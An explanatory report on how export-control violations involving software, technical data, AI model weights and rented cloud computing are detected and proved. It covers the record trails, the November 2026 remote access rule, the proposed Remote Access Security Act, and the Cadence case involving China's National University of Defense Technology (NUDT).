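# Detecting and enforcing export violations that involve software, model weights and remote access to computing power

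## Why software, data and rented computing leave no customs trail

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge people may send to foreign users. States use them chiefly to keep military rivals from obtaining useful technology. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs and enforces the controls on items with both civil and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), list controlled items by classification number. Exporters use the item, destination, recipient and intended use to determine whether they need a licence, which is BIS's written permission for the transaction. BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive specified controlled items without a licence.

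The EAR still apply to an item after it has left the United States. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within one foreign country. Much of this activity happens where American officials have no powers of their own, so enforcement often depends on a supplier coalition, a group of states that coordinate their export controls and whose companies make or host a controlled technology.

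These definitions fit physical goods more easily than files. The legal meaning of "export" predates the modern internet and was written with physical shipments and on-site equipment in mind, according to Latham & Watkins' client alert *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). An intangible transfer, in which someone sends controlled software or technical data electronically or lets a person abroad obtain it that way, can need a licence just as a physical shipment can. But the US Foreign Trade Regulations (eCFR) require exporters to report "all exports of physical goods" and exclude "electronic transmissions and intangible transfers" from that duty.

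### A shipment of servers

Suppose a server builder in Texas sells a batch of AI servers to a data centre operator in Malaysia. Such a sale has generally needed a licence since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion, but it excludes qualifying buyers with American parent companies.

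The first records are created before the goods move. BIS has the licence application, which gives the quantity and the end user. The seller and buyer each have the purchase order, the commercial invoice and a statement of end use. The seller or its agent must then file a report in the Automated Export System (AES), the government's electronic system for export data, at least two hours before the aircraft's scheduled departure. Under the eCFR rules, the report identifies the seller, the consignee abroad, any intermediary that takes possession, the country of ultimate destination, the carrier and the port. It also gives the quantity, weight and value of the goods, and any licence number and control classification that apply. The seller marks proof of the filing on the first page of the air waybill, the transport document for air freight, and the airline presents that proof to US Customs and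 Border Protection. If the AES is out of service, a licensed shipment must wait until the system is running again.

The airline's tracking system logs the consignment's movements, and on arrival the importer files a customs entry with the Malaysian authorities. The warehouse or data centre that takes delivery writes a receiving report and adds the machines to its inventory by serial number. The AES report includes the identification number of a used car but not the serial numbers of servers, so linking a particular machine to its export papers depends on the records of the manufacturer and the warehouse. All parties to the export must keep their documents for five years, during which the Census Bureau, the customs and immigration agencies and BIS can demand them.

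The customs trail is still unreliable against a determined smuggler. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate documentation checks low for effectiveness because people can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They expect such checks to work only against opponents of low to moderate sophistication. Resale also weakens the trail. When the foreign buyer is a distributor and the seller does not know the final user, the seller may properly report the distributor as the ultimate consignee, so the American filing does not identify the final user. The regulations advise special care with goods bound for Singapore, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and several other places that American goods often pass through on their way elsewhere.

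Still, evading export controls on chips takes a lot of work. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme's members allegedly replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They needed this deception because an inspector had a record of what should have been in the building and could go and check.

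### Three transfers with nothing to ship

Suppose an American chip designer keeps a controlled design file on its own server, and an engineer at a contractor in Shenzhen logs in and downloads it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), explains that BIS has long counted making software available for download abroad as an export. The EAR cover technical data as well as software. The designer's server may have logged the account, the time, the network address and the file. The designer also has the contract and any emails that granted the engineer access. The contractor has the file and perhaps a log of its own. Others have little evidence of the transfer, because the traffic that telecoms companies carry is normally encrypted and no official receives a report.

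The designer does have to keep records. *Part 762*, the recordkeeping part of BIS's EAR, covers exports of software and technology as well as goods, and sets the same five-year period. But it applies to records that the company "made or obtained" and does not by itself require anyone to log downloads, so a designer that never turned on logging has no download log to keep.

Encryption can make an export even harder to detect. Latham & Watkins describes a 2016 amendment under which storing suitably encrypted technical data on a foreign server does not count as an export, as long as the company does not intentionally choose a server in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The export happens later, when the company gives a person abroad a means of access, such as a password, a decryption key or even the file's location, so the relevant record may be a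 chat message.

An AI developer in California has trained a model that it has not published. The model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Someone with access copies the file to a rented server in another country. The original stays in place, so a stock-take would not reveal the copying as it would a missing pallet of servers. The developer's systems may have logged the reading of the file and the outgoing traffic. The company that rents out the server has an account name, payment details and possibly a log of the upload.

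The hosting company is a third party, which makes the case slightly more like a physical shipment, but it is a poor substitute for an airline or a customs office. It probably doesn't know what the file contains, and it doesn't report the upload to anyone. It may also fall outside the EAR's recordkeeping duty, which applies to people under US jurisdiction who take part in the transaction and to others on whom the EAR specifically impose it. If it does, local law and the host's own settings determine how long its logs are kept. The developer may be the victim of the copying or may have arranged it, and an outsider can hardly tell which without the developer's logs.

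BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule removed the classification number for weights. Any licence requirement for exporting a copy of the weights must now come from another provision.

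The Texan servers are now installed in Malaysia with their paperwork in order. A company headquartered in China needs a licence to buy the kind of chips they contain and has none. Its Singapore subsidiary rents a cluster of these chips from the data centre operator through a reseller. The operator is a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power in its data centres. It sells the subsidiary remote access, which means that only instructions and results travel over the network and the customer never takes possession of the hardware.

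The provider and the reseller hold nearly all the evidence. They have the contract, the customer's identity papers, the invoices, and logs showing which chips the system assigned to each account and who logged in. The customer has copies of some of these records. A bank can see the payment but not what it was for. When a reseller is involved, the provider may have dealt only with the reseller, and the reseller only with the customer's subsidiary.

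For most of the history of cloud computing, this arrangement needed no licence. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley. The EAR's record duty therefore apparently did not apply to the rental either, even where the chips themselves were subject to control. The rule that took effect in November 2026 changed this for large rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through remote computing in third countries. In outline, an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is in a D:5 country or Macau. The threshold is 12,000,000 units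 of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of chip capacity.

The rule applies to the chips, not to the rental as such. Morrison Foerster note that the control also covers a change of use after the original export, whoever holds the chips by then. The later rental can therefore be unlawful even if every document in the Texan seller's file is accurate. The AES report shows that the servers went to Malaysia, but it has no field for the customers who later rent them.

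### Whose records they are

The table compares the shipment with the three intangible cases. The five-year periods require that existing records be kept, but do not guarantee that anyone made them.

| Transfer | Main records | Who holds them | How long | Outsiders who see it as it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers flown to Malaysia | AES report, invoice, air waybill, customs entry, receiving report, serial numbers | Seller, buyer, airline, warehouse, US and Malaysian authorities | Five years for all parties to the US export | Airline and two customs services; BIS has access to the AES report |
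| Design file downloaded in Shenzhen | Server log, access permissions, emails, contract | Designer; contractor | Five years for the designer | None |
| Weights copied to a foreign server | Storage and network logs; host's account records | Developer; foreign host | Five years for the developer, if the copy counts as an export; otherwise the host's own practice | The host, which probably cannot tell what the file is |
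| Cluster rented in Malaysia | Contract, customer file, invoices, allocation and login logs | Cloud provider, reseller, tenant | Doubtful under the EAR before November 2026; otherwise contract, local law and the provider's settings | A bank, which sees only the payment |

When goods are shipped by air, an investigator can compare the seller's invoice with the airline's tracking data and a foreign customs entry. Different parties create these records for their own reasons, and governments already hold some of them. A seller who wants to hide the destination has to give the government false information before the aircraft leaves, which carries its own civil and criminal penalties, and then keep the story consistent with the other parties' records. An exporter who wants to hide an intangible transfer can usually do so without telling the government anything.

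Most of the evidence in the intangible cases belongs to the supplier, who may be the offender. The chip designer may have skipped the licence to save time, and the cloud provider has been earning rent. A log that proves the violation is evidence against the company that keeps it, which gives the company a reason to destroy it. Part 762 offers some protection, because once any government agency has asked for a record, even informally, the holder may not destroy it without that agency's written permission. But the agency has to suspect something before it can ask, and it gets no advance notice of a download comparable to the report that the AES produces on every licensed shipment before departure. The regulations describe the AES as a means of identifying suspicious cargo and, where necessary, confiscating it.

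A supplier acting in good faith may also lack the information that determines whether an export is legal. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

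How easily officials can obtain a supplier's records depends a good deal on where the supplier is. Within the United States, BIS can request them, issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. People abroad who are subject to the recordkeeping requirement must also produce their records, but Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. They also describe auditing the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to customers as a novel method that nobody was yet using to verify export controls when they wrote. BIS is poorly equipped to do this work alone. They describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and doubt that even the $450 million requested for the 2027 fiscal year would fully close the shortfall.

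Governments in a supplier coalition have to arrange to cooperate even when tracking physical goods. US federal regulations (eCFR) forbid the American exporter and its agent to disclose their Automated Export System (AES) report to a foreign government, so Malaysian officials who want to compare it with their own customs entry have to go through Washington. A rented computing cluster has no such pair of official filings to compare, so the coalition would have to start with the provider's own logs.

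## Working out which act was unlawful and what must be proved

To prove a violation of the EAR, an investigator must show that an item was controlled, that someone exported, reexported or transferred it, and that the destination, recipient or intended use meant that a licence was required. The investigator must also show that no licence or exception covered the transaction. Some rules also require proof that the exporter knew a particular fact, such as who would end up using the item.

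It helps to choose the rule before collecting evidence, because one set of events can involve several possible offences. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes US suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Sending the chips to China without a licence would break a long-standing American rule, and finding the servers there would provide most of the proof. A false declaration would fall under Singaporean law, wherever the servers ended up. On the usual reading of the EAR, renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia needed no American licence before November 2026.

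A licence is a defence only if the exporter keeps to its terms. A January 2026 policy in the Federal Register on licences for chip exports to China requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. If a recipient skips those checks, BIS may have a case even though the shipment was lawful.

### Civil liability, knowledge and wilfulness

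In many civil cases BIS does not have to prove what the exporter knew or intended. A federal appeals court held in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993) that the government could impose civil export penalties under strict liability, so an honest mistake is no defence. A company that sends controlled technical data to China because an employee misread the classification list has still committed a violation. BIS only has to show that the violation more likely than not took place.

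A criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that wilfulness generally means knowing that one's conduct is unlawful, even if one does not know which law it breaks. A federal appeals court applied the same test to exports to Iran in *United States v. Mousavi* (2010). Prosecutors therefore look for evidence of this knowledge, such as a warning from a compliance officer, a false description on an invoice, or a message suggesting that a deal go through a different subsidiary.

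Under the EAR, knowledge means knowledge of facts, not of the law. It includes actual knowledge that something is true or will become true, and awareness of a high probability of it. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. For example, a salesperson at a cloud provider who knows that a customer's parent company is in Hangzhou, but has never heard of the remote access rule, has knowledge of the customer's parent but has not acted wilfully.

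Where a rule includes knowledge as an element, BIS must prove it even in a civil case. The rule against sending listed technical data to China depends on the item and the destination, so BIS can bring a civil case without showing knowledge. The November 2026 remote access rule, however, depends on what the chips will be used for and applies only to a party that knows about that use.

A provider cannot avoid knowledge by asking no questions. BIS guidance tells exporters to look for red flags, which are circumstances that oblige them to inquire further, and warns them not to block information they would receive in the normal course of business. A newly formed Singapore company that rents thousands of chips, has no visible staff and pays from an account in Shenzhen presents several red flags. If the provider inquired and received a plausible but false answer, BIS would have a much weaker case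 against the provider and a stronger one against the customer.

### When a download or a viewing counts as an export

The download in Shenzhen is legally the simplest of the three cases. It is an export, and BIS treats the company that gave the foreign engineer access as the exporter. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technical data to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

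The hard part may be proving that the file was controlled. The EAR control technical data according to what it is needed for, such as developing or producing a particular kind of chip. A server log that records a file name, a time and an address in Shenzhen does not show what the file's contents are needed for. An engineer has to examine the file as it was on the day of the download, so the investigator needs a copy of that version as well as the log.

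If the Shenzhen engineer viewed the file on screen without downloading it, whether this was an export depends on what the engineer received. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes BIS's historical position on software hosted on an American server. Letting foreigners use it remotely was not an export, provided they could not download it and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. An engineer who runs a hosted simulation program and gets back a temperature estimate may therefore have received nothing controlled. But if the engineer reads a controlled chip layout on screen, they have received the technical data even though no file was saved in Shenzhen.

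Permission to open a file is weaker evidence of a release if nobody used it. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technical data is not a release, because nothing has yet been revealed. The investigator should therefore look for a record of the engineer opening the file, not only the entry that gave the engineer's account permission to open it.

Published material is outside the EAR, with a few exceptions, notably for some encryption software. Technical data or software is published when its holder has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example on an open website, in a library or at a conference that anyone may attend. If the chip designer had put the same layout on a public website before the engineer downloaded it, the download would probably not be a violation. A file supplied only under a confidentiality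 agreement is normally not published, however many contractors have it. The exclusion also covers AI model weights that developers release for anyone to download.

The exclusion for encrypted transfers applies only if the data is unclassified and stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and nobody in between has the means to decrypt it. The encryption must also meet a US government standard for cryptographic modules or be equally effective. A transfer that uses ordinary web encryption may fail the end-to-end requirement, because a hosting company may decrypt the file on arrival and store it in readable form.

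If the transfer qualifies, the export happens only when someone hands over the key, and the EAR also require proof that this person knew that doing so would release the data without the necessary authorisation. A log of the upload is then of little use, because the investigator needs to know who sent the key, to whom, and what the sender understood about the recipient.

### What remains of the control on model weights

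An investigator looking into copied weights may find that the most obvious rule no longer exists. BIS placed its January 2025 control on weights under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and BIS gave up enforcement two days earlier. It formally removed the control in November 2026, having never used it.

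Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR after the removal. An American item without a specific entry on the control list can still need a licence if it goes to an embargoed country, to an organisation that BIS has restricted, or to a prohibited use such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But the investigator now has to prove more about the recipient. Under ECCN 4E091, the size of the training run and the absence of a licence could have made up much of the case. Without that entry, putting a copy of the Californian developer's weights on a rented server in Germany may be lawful, and any violation may happen only when a Chinese company on the Entity List obtains the copy.

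If an outsider stole the weights, the developer has not exported them in any ordinary sense, and the thief is the more natural defendant. Prosecutors may prefer to charge the thief with computer intrusion or trade-secret theft, since neither charge requires proof that the weights needed an export licence.

Several provisions of the EAR also allow BIS to impose a licence requirement for particular items or recipients by notifying a company individually, without writing a general rule. BIS did this in August 2022, when it wrote to Nvidia to restrict sales of the A100 and H100 chips to China, weeks before it published a general control. The June 2026 notice that Khawam describes, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily, appears to be a similar use of export controls.

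The Anthropic order is difficult to reconcile with BIS's older position on hosted software. Most Claude customers send text to Anthropic's servers and receive text back without obtaining the weights, so on the reasoning Wiley describes, they have received no export of the model. Commerce may have taken a broader view of what counts as exporting a model or relied on some other power. Anthropic's compliance does not settle the question, because a company can obey an order without accepting its legal theory.

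An individual notice helps investigators because it proves that the recipient knew about the licence requirement. If the company kept exporting afterwards, wilfulness would be much easier to show. But the notice binds only the companies that receive it, so another developer with an equally capable model would not be subject to the requirement until BIS notified it too or made a general rule.

### Why renting was different from buying

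Before November 2026, the Chinese company in the Malaysian case could not buy the chips without a licence, even through its Singapore subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary of BIS's June guidance, explains that the licence requirement covers companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau wherever they operate. The requirement predates the 2025 framework, so BIS's decision not to enforce that framework did not suspend it.

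In advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014, however, BIS took the view that renting the same chips to a tenant is not an export to that tenant, no matter how powerful the machine is. If the provider also sent the tenant controlled software or technical data, that would be a separate export, and the opinions would not cover it.

Despite the opinions, BIS warned in May 2025 that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for Chinese companies and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An investigator would have had to prove that purpose. A tenant that rented the Malaysian cluster to train a general-purpose chatbot would normally have been outside the warning.

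### The November 2026 remote access rule

Wiley concludes that the new rule substantially narrows the position BIS took in its old opinions but does not entirely overturn it. Section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to move or reassign chips when the party doing so knows that the chips will serve certain customers on a large scale. BIS did not declare that logging in to a foreign computer is an export.

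The rule covers the main classifications of advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters cannot use the *de minimis* provisions, which normally exempt foreign-made products containing only a small share of controlled American parts. A covered American chip therefore remains subject to the rule when it is built into a Taiwanese server.

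The regulated act is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. According to the preamble to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a party needs a licence when it has "knowledge" that the chips are destined for a data centre that will provide "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to a covered company. The word "indirect" matters in the Malaysian case because the operator deals with a reseller, which in turn deals with the Chinese company's subsidiary.

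The threshold for a significant volume is 12,000,000 TPP, roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. It measures the capacity a tenant can access, regardless of how much the tenant uses. A tenant with access to 10,000,000 TPP is therefore below the threshold even if it runs the chips day and night for a year.

Dividing a cluster between buildings does not necessarily keep an operator under the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies across linked data centres, which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose the Malaysian operator gives the same tenant 7,000,000 TPP in each of two buildings. The operator is over the limit if the buildings operate as one system, because the total is then 14,000,000, but not if they are separate. The investigator would need network diagrams and scheduling records to tell the difference,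 since an ordinary internet connection between two sites does not obviously make them a unified whole.

It is also unclear whether computing power supplied to different customers should be added together. The preamble refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, and in another to "companies" headquartered there. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 7,000,000 TPP each would exceed the threshold together but not separately. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, which suggests that the firm thinks the combined total may count. An investigator would have a safer case if one customer exceeded the threshold alone.

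The Singapore subsidiary is a covered customer because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Where a user logs in does not change the employer's status, whether a German company's engineer connects from Shanghai or a Chinese company's engineer connects from Singapore. BIS also expects data centres to examine direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. A minority Chinese shareholder is therefore a reason to look further, but does not by itself change where the company is headquartered.

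When a data centre starts serving covered companies after the original export, BIS requires a licence from the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer", even if the servers stay where they are. For example, a Malaysian operator that lawfully bought its chips to serve local banks may need a licence before it leases most of them to a Chinese AI company.

Operators that were already serving such customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. According to the preamble, those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This is an unusual threat to cut off later supplies of chips, and the phrase does not clearly make the continuing service itself a violation. Nothing is exported and no use changes when an existing tenant carries on as before. An investigator should therefore find out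 whether the operator continued an old service or enlarged it, since a new allocation of chips could be a transfer under the main rule.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show users. The exception makes the tenant's purpose relevant to a rule that otherwise depends mostly on ownership and capacity. A Chinese retailer could rent a large cluster for product recommendations without triggering the licence requirement, but the same chips could later train a general language model. Morrison Foerster list how this exception interacts with the 90-day provision among the issues that operators have to work out.

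The Texan exporter also faces the rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia, which applies regardless of who the eventual tenant is. Exempt sales to American-headquartered buyers require monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. If the exporter shipped after 19 November without a licence or an exemption, BIS could bring a civil case based on the destination alone, without proving anything about remote access. If the data centre were in Japan, the investigator would probably have to rely on section 744.24 and prove that the exporter knew about the Chinese tenant.

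### What the rule makes the investigator prove

Applied to the Malaysian rental, section 744.24 requires evidence from several stages of a chip's life. The login logs come near the end.

| Element | What the investigator has to show | Where the evidence is likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| Covered item | The cluster contains chips in the listed classifications | Purchase orders, product specifications, serial numbers |
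| Regulated act | Somebody exported, reexported or transferred the chips, or changed their use | Delivery papers; the lease or allocation that created the new use |
| Covered customer | The tenant or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China | Company registers, contracts, the provider's customer file |
| Significant volume | The access exceeded 12,000,000 TPP at one data centre or several linked ones | Capacity contract, allocation records, network design |
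| Knowledge | The party making the sale or transfer knew of that use when it acted | Emails, sales notes, due-diligence reports, unanswered red flags |
| No authorisation | BIS had issued no licence and the recommender exception did not apply | BIS licence database; evidence of the tenant's work |

The main difficulty is proving what a company knew when it acted. Suppose the Texan company ships the servers in March, when the Malaysian operator plans to serve local banks. In June the banks withdraw and the operator leases the whole cluster to the Singapore subsidiary. Logs from July may prove that the Chinese company's staff used the chips, but not that the Texan exporter knew in March that they would. The operator is a better target because it changed the use in June, and its emails and the lease would show what it knew by then.

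Knowledge is harder to prove when a reseller is involved. The operator may know how many chips it supplied but not who the final customer is, while the reseller knows the customer but not whether the data centres are linked. BIS can argue that the operator deliberately avoided learning who the customer was, particularly if the reseller was new and wanted an unusually large cluster. Without such evidence, BIS may be able to prove that the arrangement existed but not that either company knew all the facts that made it unlawful.

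In other respects, tying the rule to the chips makes the government's job easier. The test is whether the data centre *will* provide significant access, so a signed capacity contract may be enough even if the tenant has not yet logged in. Investigators do not have to connect every login to a named employee in China. Apart from the recommender exception, they usually do not have to show what the tenant computed either, and it is much simpler to prove that a Chinese company rented 15,000,000 TPP than to prove that it trained a military model.

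Allocation logs are more useful than login records for this purpose. Suppose a tenant has 9,000,000 TPP in May and the operator assigns it another 4,000,000 on 3 June. The allocation log records when the tenant crossed the threshold, so the investigator can search the operator's correspondence from the preceding weeks. A login on 10 June shows only that somebody used the account, not how much capacity was available or what the operator believed about the customer.

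### Disputed claims about earlier rentals

Lawyers disagree about whether some of these arrangements were already unlawful before November 2026. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about earlier data centre deployments "significant but contestable". The dispute matters because many Chinese companies rented chips abroad when the industry understood this to be lawful, and providers still have records of those rentals.

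BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, and also states in the preamble that a licence was already necessary to export or transfer advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The outcome of a case could depend on how broadly "for" is read. If it covers chips that a Malaysian operator buys to serve a Chinese tenant, the seller or the operator may have needed a licence well before the new rule.

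The broader reading has some merit. The 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned the provision of computing capacity, and they did not necessarily excuse an earlier sale of the hardware. If a Chinese company chose the servers, paid for them in advance and had use of the whole building for the life of the chips, the local operator might look like a purchasing agent, even if the contract was called a rental.

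BIS's case against an ordinary cloud provider with many customers looks weak. Wiley state that the controls did not previously bar data centres from providing remote access to places where an export of the chips would have needed a licence. Crowell & Moring report that BIS's June guidance did not require bona fide data centre operators acting consistently with the EAR to stop their ongoing use or servicing of the chips, until further notice. BIS would also have had little reason to write a detailed new rule with a threshold if the earlier one already covered every large rental to a Chinese company. A criminal case would be even harder, because a defendant could cite two official opinions as grounds for believing that the rental was lawful.

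BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, so the formal record of industry's objections is still incomplete. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation in particular. Both matter to a provider whose sites share a network, because it may have to redesign its operations to know whether it needs a licence. The rule's authorship is unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will have to interpret and enforce language it did not write, though this does not make the rule invalid.

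### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins, it would give BIS authority over foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR, including access through the internet or a cloud service. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, identifies the Senate version as S. 3519 and expects closer scrutiny of cloud contracts with foreign users, especially those with possible links to China. In mid-November, ABC News still reported only that the House had passed it. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

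An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments are resisting the revised bill, wary of giving the United States sweeping authority over a service that crosses borders. Their concern is understandable, since American law can already restrict what a Malaysian provider does with American chips, and the bill would also let BIS regulate its customers' access to them.

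The Act would matter even though BIS now has a remote access rule. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that existing controls do not clearly cover computing power that a customer rents through the cloud. Section 744.24 avoids part of this problem by regulating the chips, but it still requires an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. If a Chinese company rents a cluster in Virginia, the chips may never have left the United States, so the rule appears not to apply. The Act would let BIS write a rule that covered the access itself, wherever the data centre was.

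Under such a rule, the regulated act could become the provider's opening of an account for a covered customer or its assignment of chips to one, and the log of that event could prove it directly. Investigators would no longer have to reconstruct what a chip exporter knew months earlier. Depending on how BIS drafted the rule, the government might still have to prove that the provider knew who the customer was, and a criminal case would still require proof of wilfulness.

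How much of this is possible depends on the wording of the final law. IAPS argues that the Senate text's definition of cloud infrastructure services is too narrow and should be broadened. If the definition stays narrow, a provider might be able to offer much the same computing power as a service outside it, and an investigator would first have to prove what kind of service the customer had bought.

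## How past software and technical data violations were found and proved

Only a few published cases concern software or technical data. Most of the companies settled, so courts have tested little of the evidence. However, the settlement papers describe in detail which records the authorities used.

### Cadence: a military university behind another name

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips and test the designs before manufacture. In July 2025 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and settled a parallel civil case with BIS. Its tools had gone to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American parts in supercomputers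 that the agency believed supported nuclear weapons work.

Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) through a customer account in the name of Central South CAD Center. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Cadence describes at least 56 unlawful exports between 2015 and 2020, worth about $45.3 million. Employees installed hardware on the university's campus and emailed software licence keys to NUDT addresses. University staff downloaded software and chip designs from Cadence's online portals.

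The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) values the hardware that Cadence sold or lent at about $31.9 million, the software at $2.6 million, and the reusable chip designs, which customers build into their own chips, at $10.8 million. The software and designs, about 30% of the total value, could therefore have been transferred without a physical shipment.

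None of the technology was especially sensitive. Some items were not on the control list, and the listed ones needed a licence only for a few destinations. Cadence needed a licence because of the recipient, so investigators had to prove that CSCC was really NUDT and that people at Cadence knew it.

Cadence's own business records proved the first point. Its customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, but NUDT's campus includes 54 Deya Road. The database also listed NUDT professors as CSCC's contacts. In 2014, a salesperson asked for training invitations for "seven guys" from CSCC. The subsidiary addressed the letters to NUDT's School of Computer and wrote that the university would pay for the trip to France. A 2017 expense report for meals in Changsha named the customer as CSCC in one place and as NUDT in two others. Field technicians, who had to visit the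 equipment, described the site as a military campus without internet access.

Staff wrote these records while claiming expenses, arranging visas and repairing machines. They had little reason to hide the real customer, and a false name is hard to maintain across so many departments.

### How the two agencies showed knowledge

The Department of Justice had to prove that the violations were wilful. On the day BIS listed NUDT, Cadence's export control officer told staff by email that sales to the university would now require licences. In March 2016 a regional sales director told a sales meeting that the US government had "embargoed" NUDT. This evidence showed that the people handling the account knew the rule.

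Other messages showed that employees were hiding the customer's identity. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to write CSCC in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 an account executive and an NUDT professor agreed by email to carry on under the CSCC name. In October 2019 a sales manager had a colleague recall a weekly customer email that mentioned the People's Liberation Army in connection with CSCC, and resend it without the reference.

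The Department of Justice also recorded a financial motive for the account executive, because commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of the executive's pay in 2020. Such commissions made up between 0.47% and 1.44% of pay for the three managers above, so money explains the executive's conduct better than theirs.

BIS used a lower standard for the same 56 exports. It charged Cadence with having "reason to know" who the customer was, which includes being aware that a fact is highly probable. This allowed BIS to use evidence from people outside China who knew only some of the facts. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Cadence had reviewed the customer's credit since 2011 without ever obtaining its financial accounts. A finance executive suggested relying on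 its payment history instead, and the subsidiary then made another $15.6 million in exports.

The vice president for the Asia Pacific region had meanwhile told colleagues that CSCC designed the TianHe supercomputers, which were the reason BIS had listed NUDT. Neither he nor the credit manager wrote that CSCC was NUDT, but between them they described a customer that had no public existence and was building a military university's supercomputers.

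Cadence had obtained a letter of assurance from CSCC in January 2019. *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, concludes that such self-certifications do not overcome red flags unless the seller also checks them. The firm calls the Cadence settlement the first significant corporate settlement based expressly on the full definition of knowledge, after a $5.8 million one in 2024. The precedent is useful to investigators, but because Cadence admitted the conduct, no judge had to decide how much circumstantial evidence is enough.

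### Cadence found the problem and then repeated it

Cadence discovered the link months before it heard from the government. In mid-2020, a change to the rules on military users prompted its compliance staff to review Chinese customers. They found no public record of CSCC, but Cadence's own files contained the NUDT email addresses and records of the hardware installations. Cadence stopped dealing with CSCC in September 2020 but did not report the violations. BIS sent it a subpoena in February 2021. The plea agreement gives no reason for the subpoena, so it is unclear whether the case began with a tip, intelligence or BIS's own analysis.

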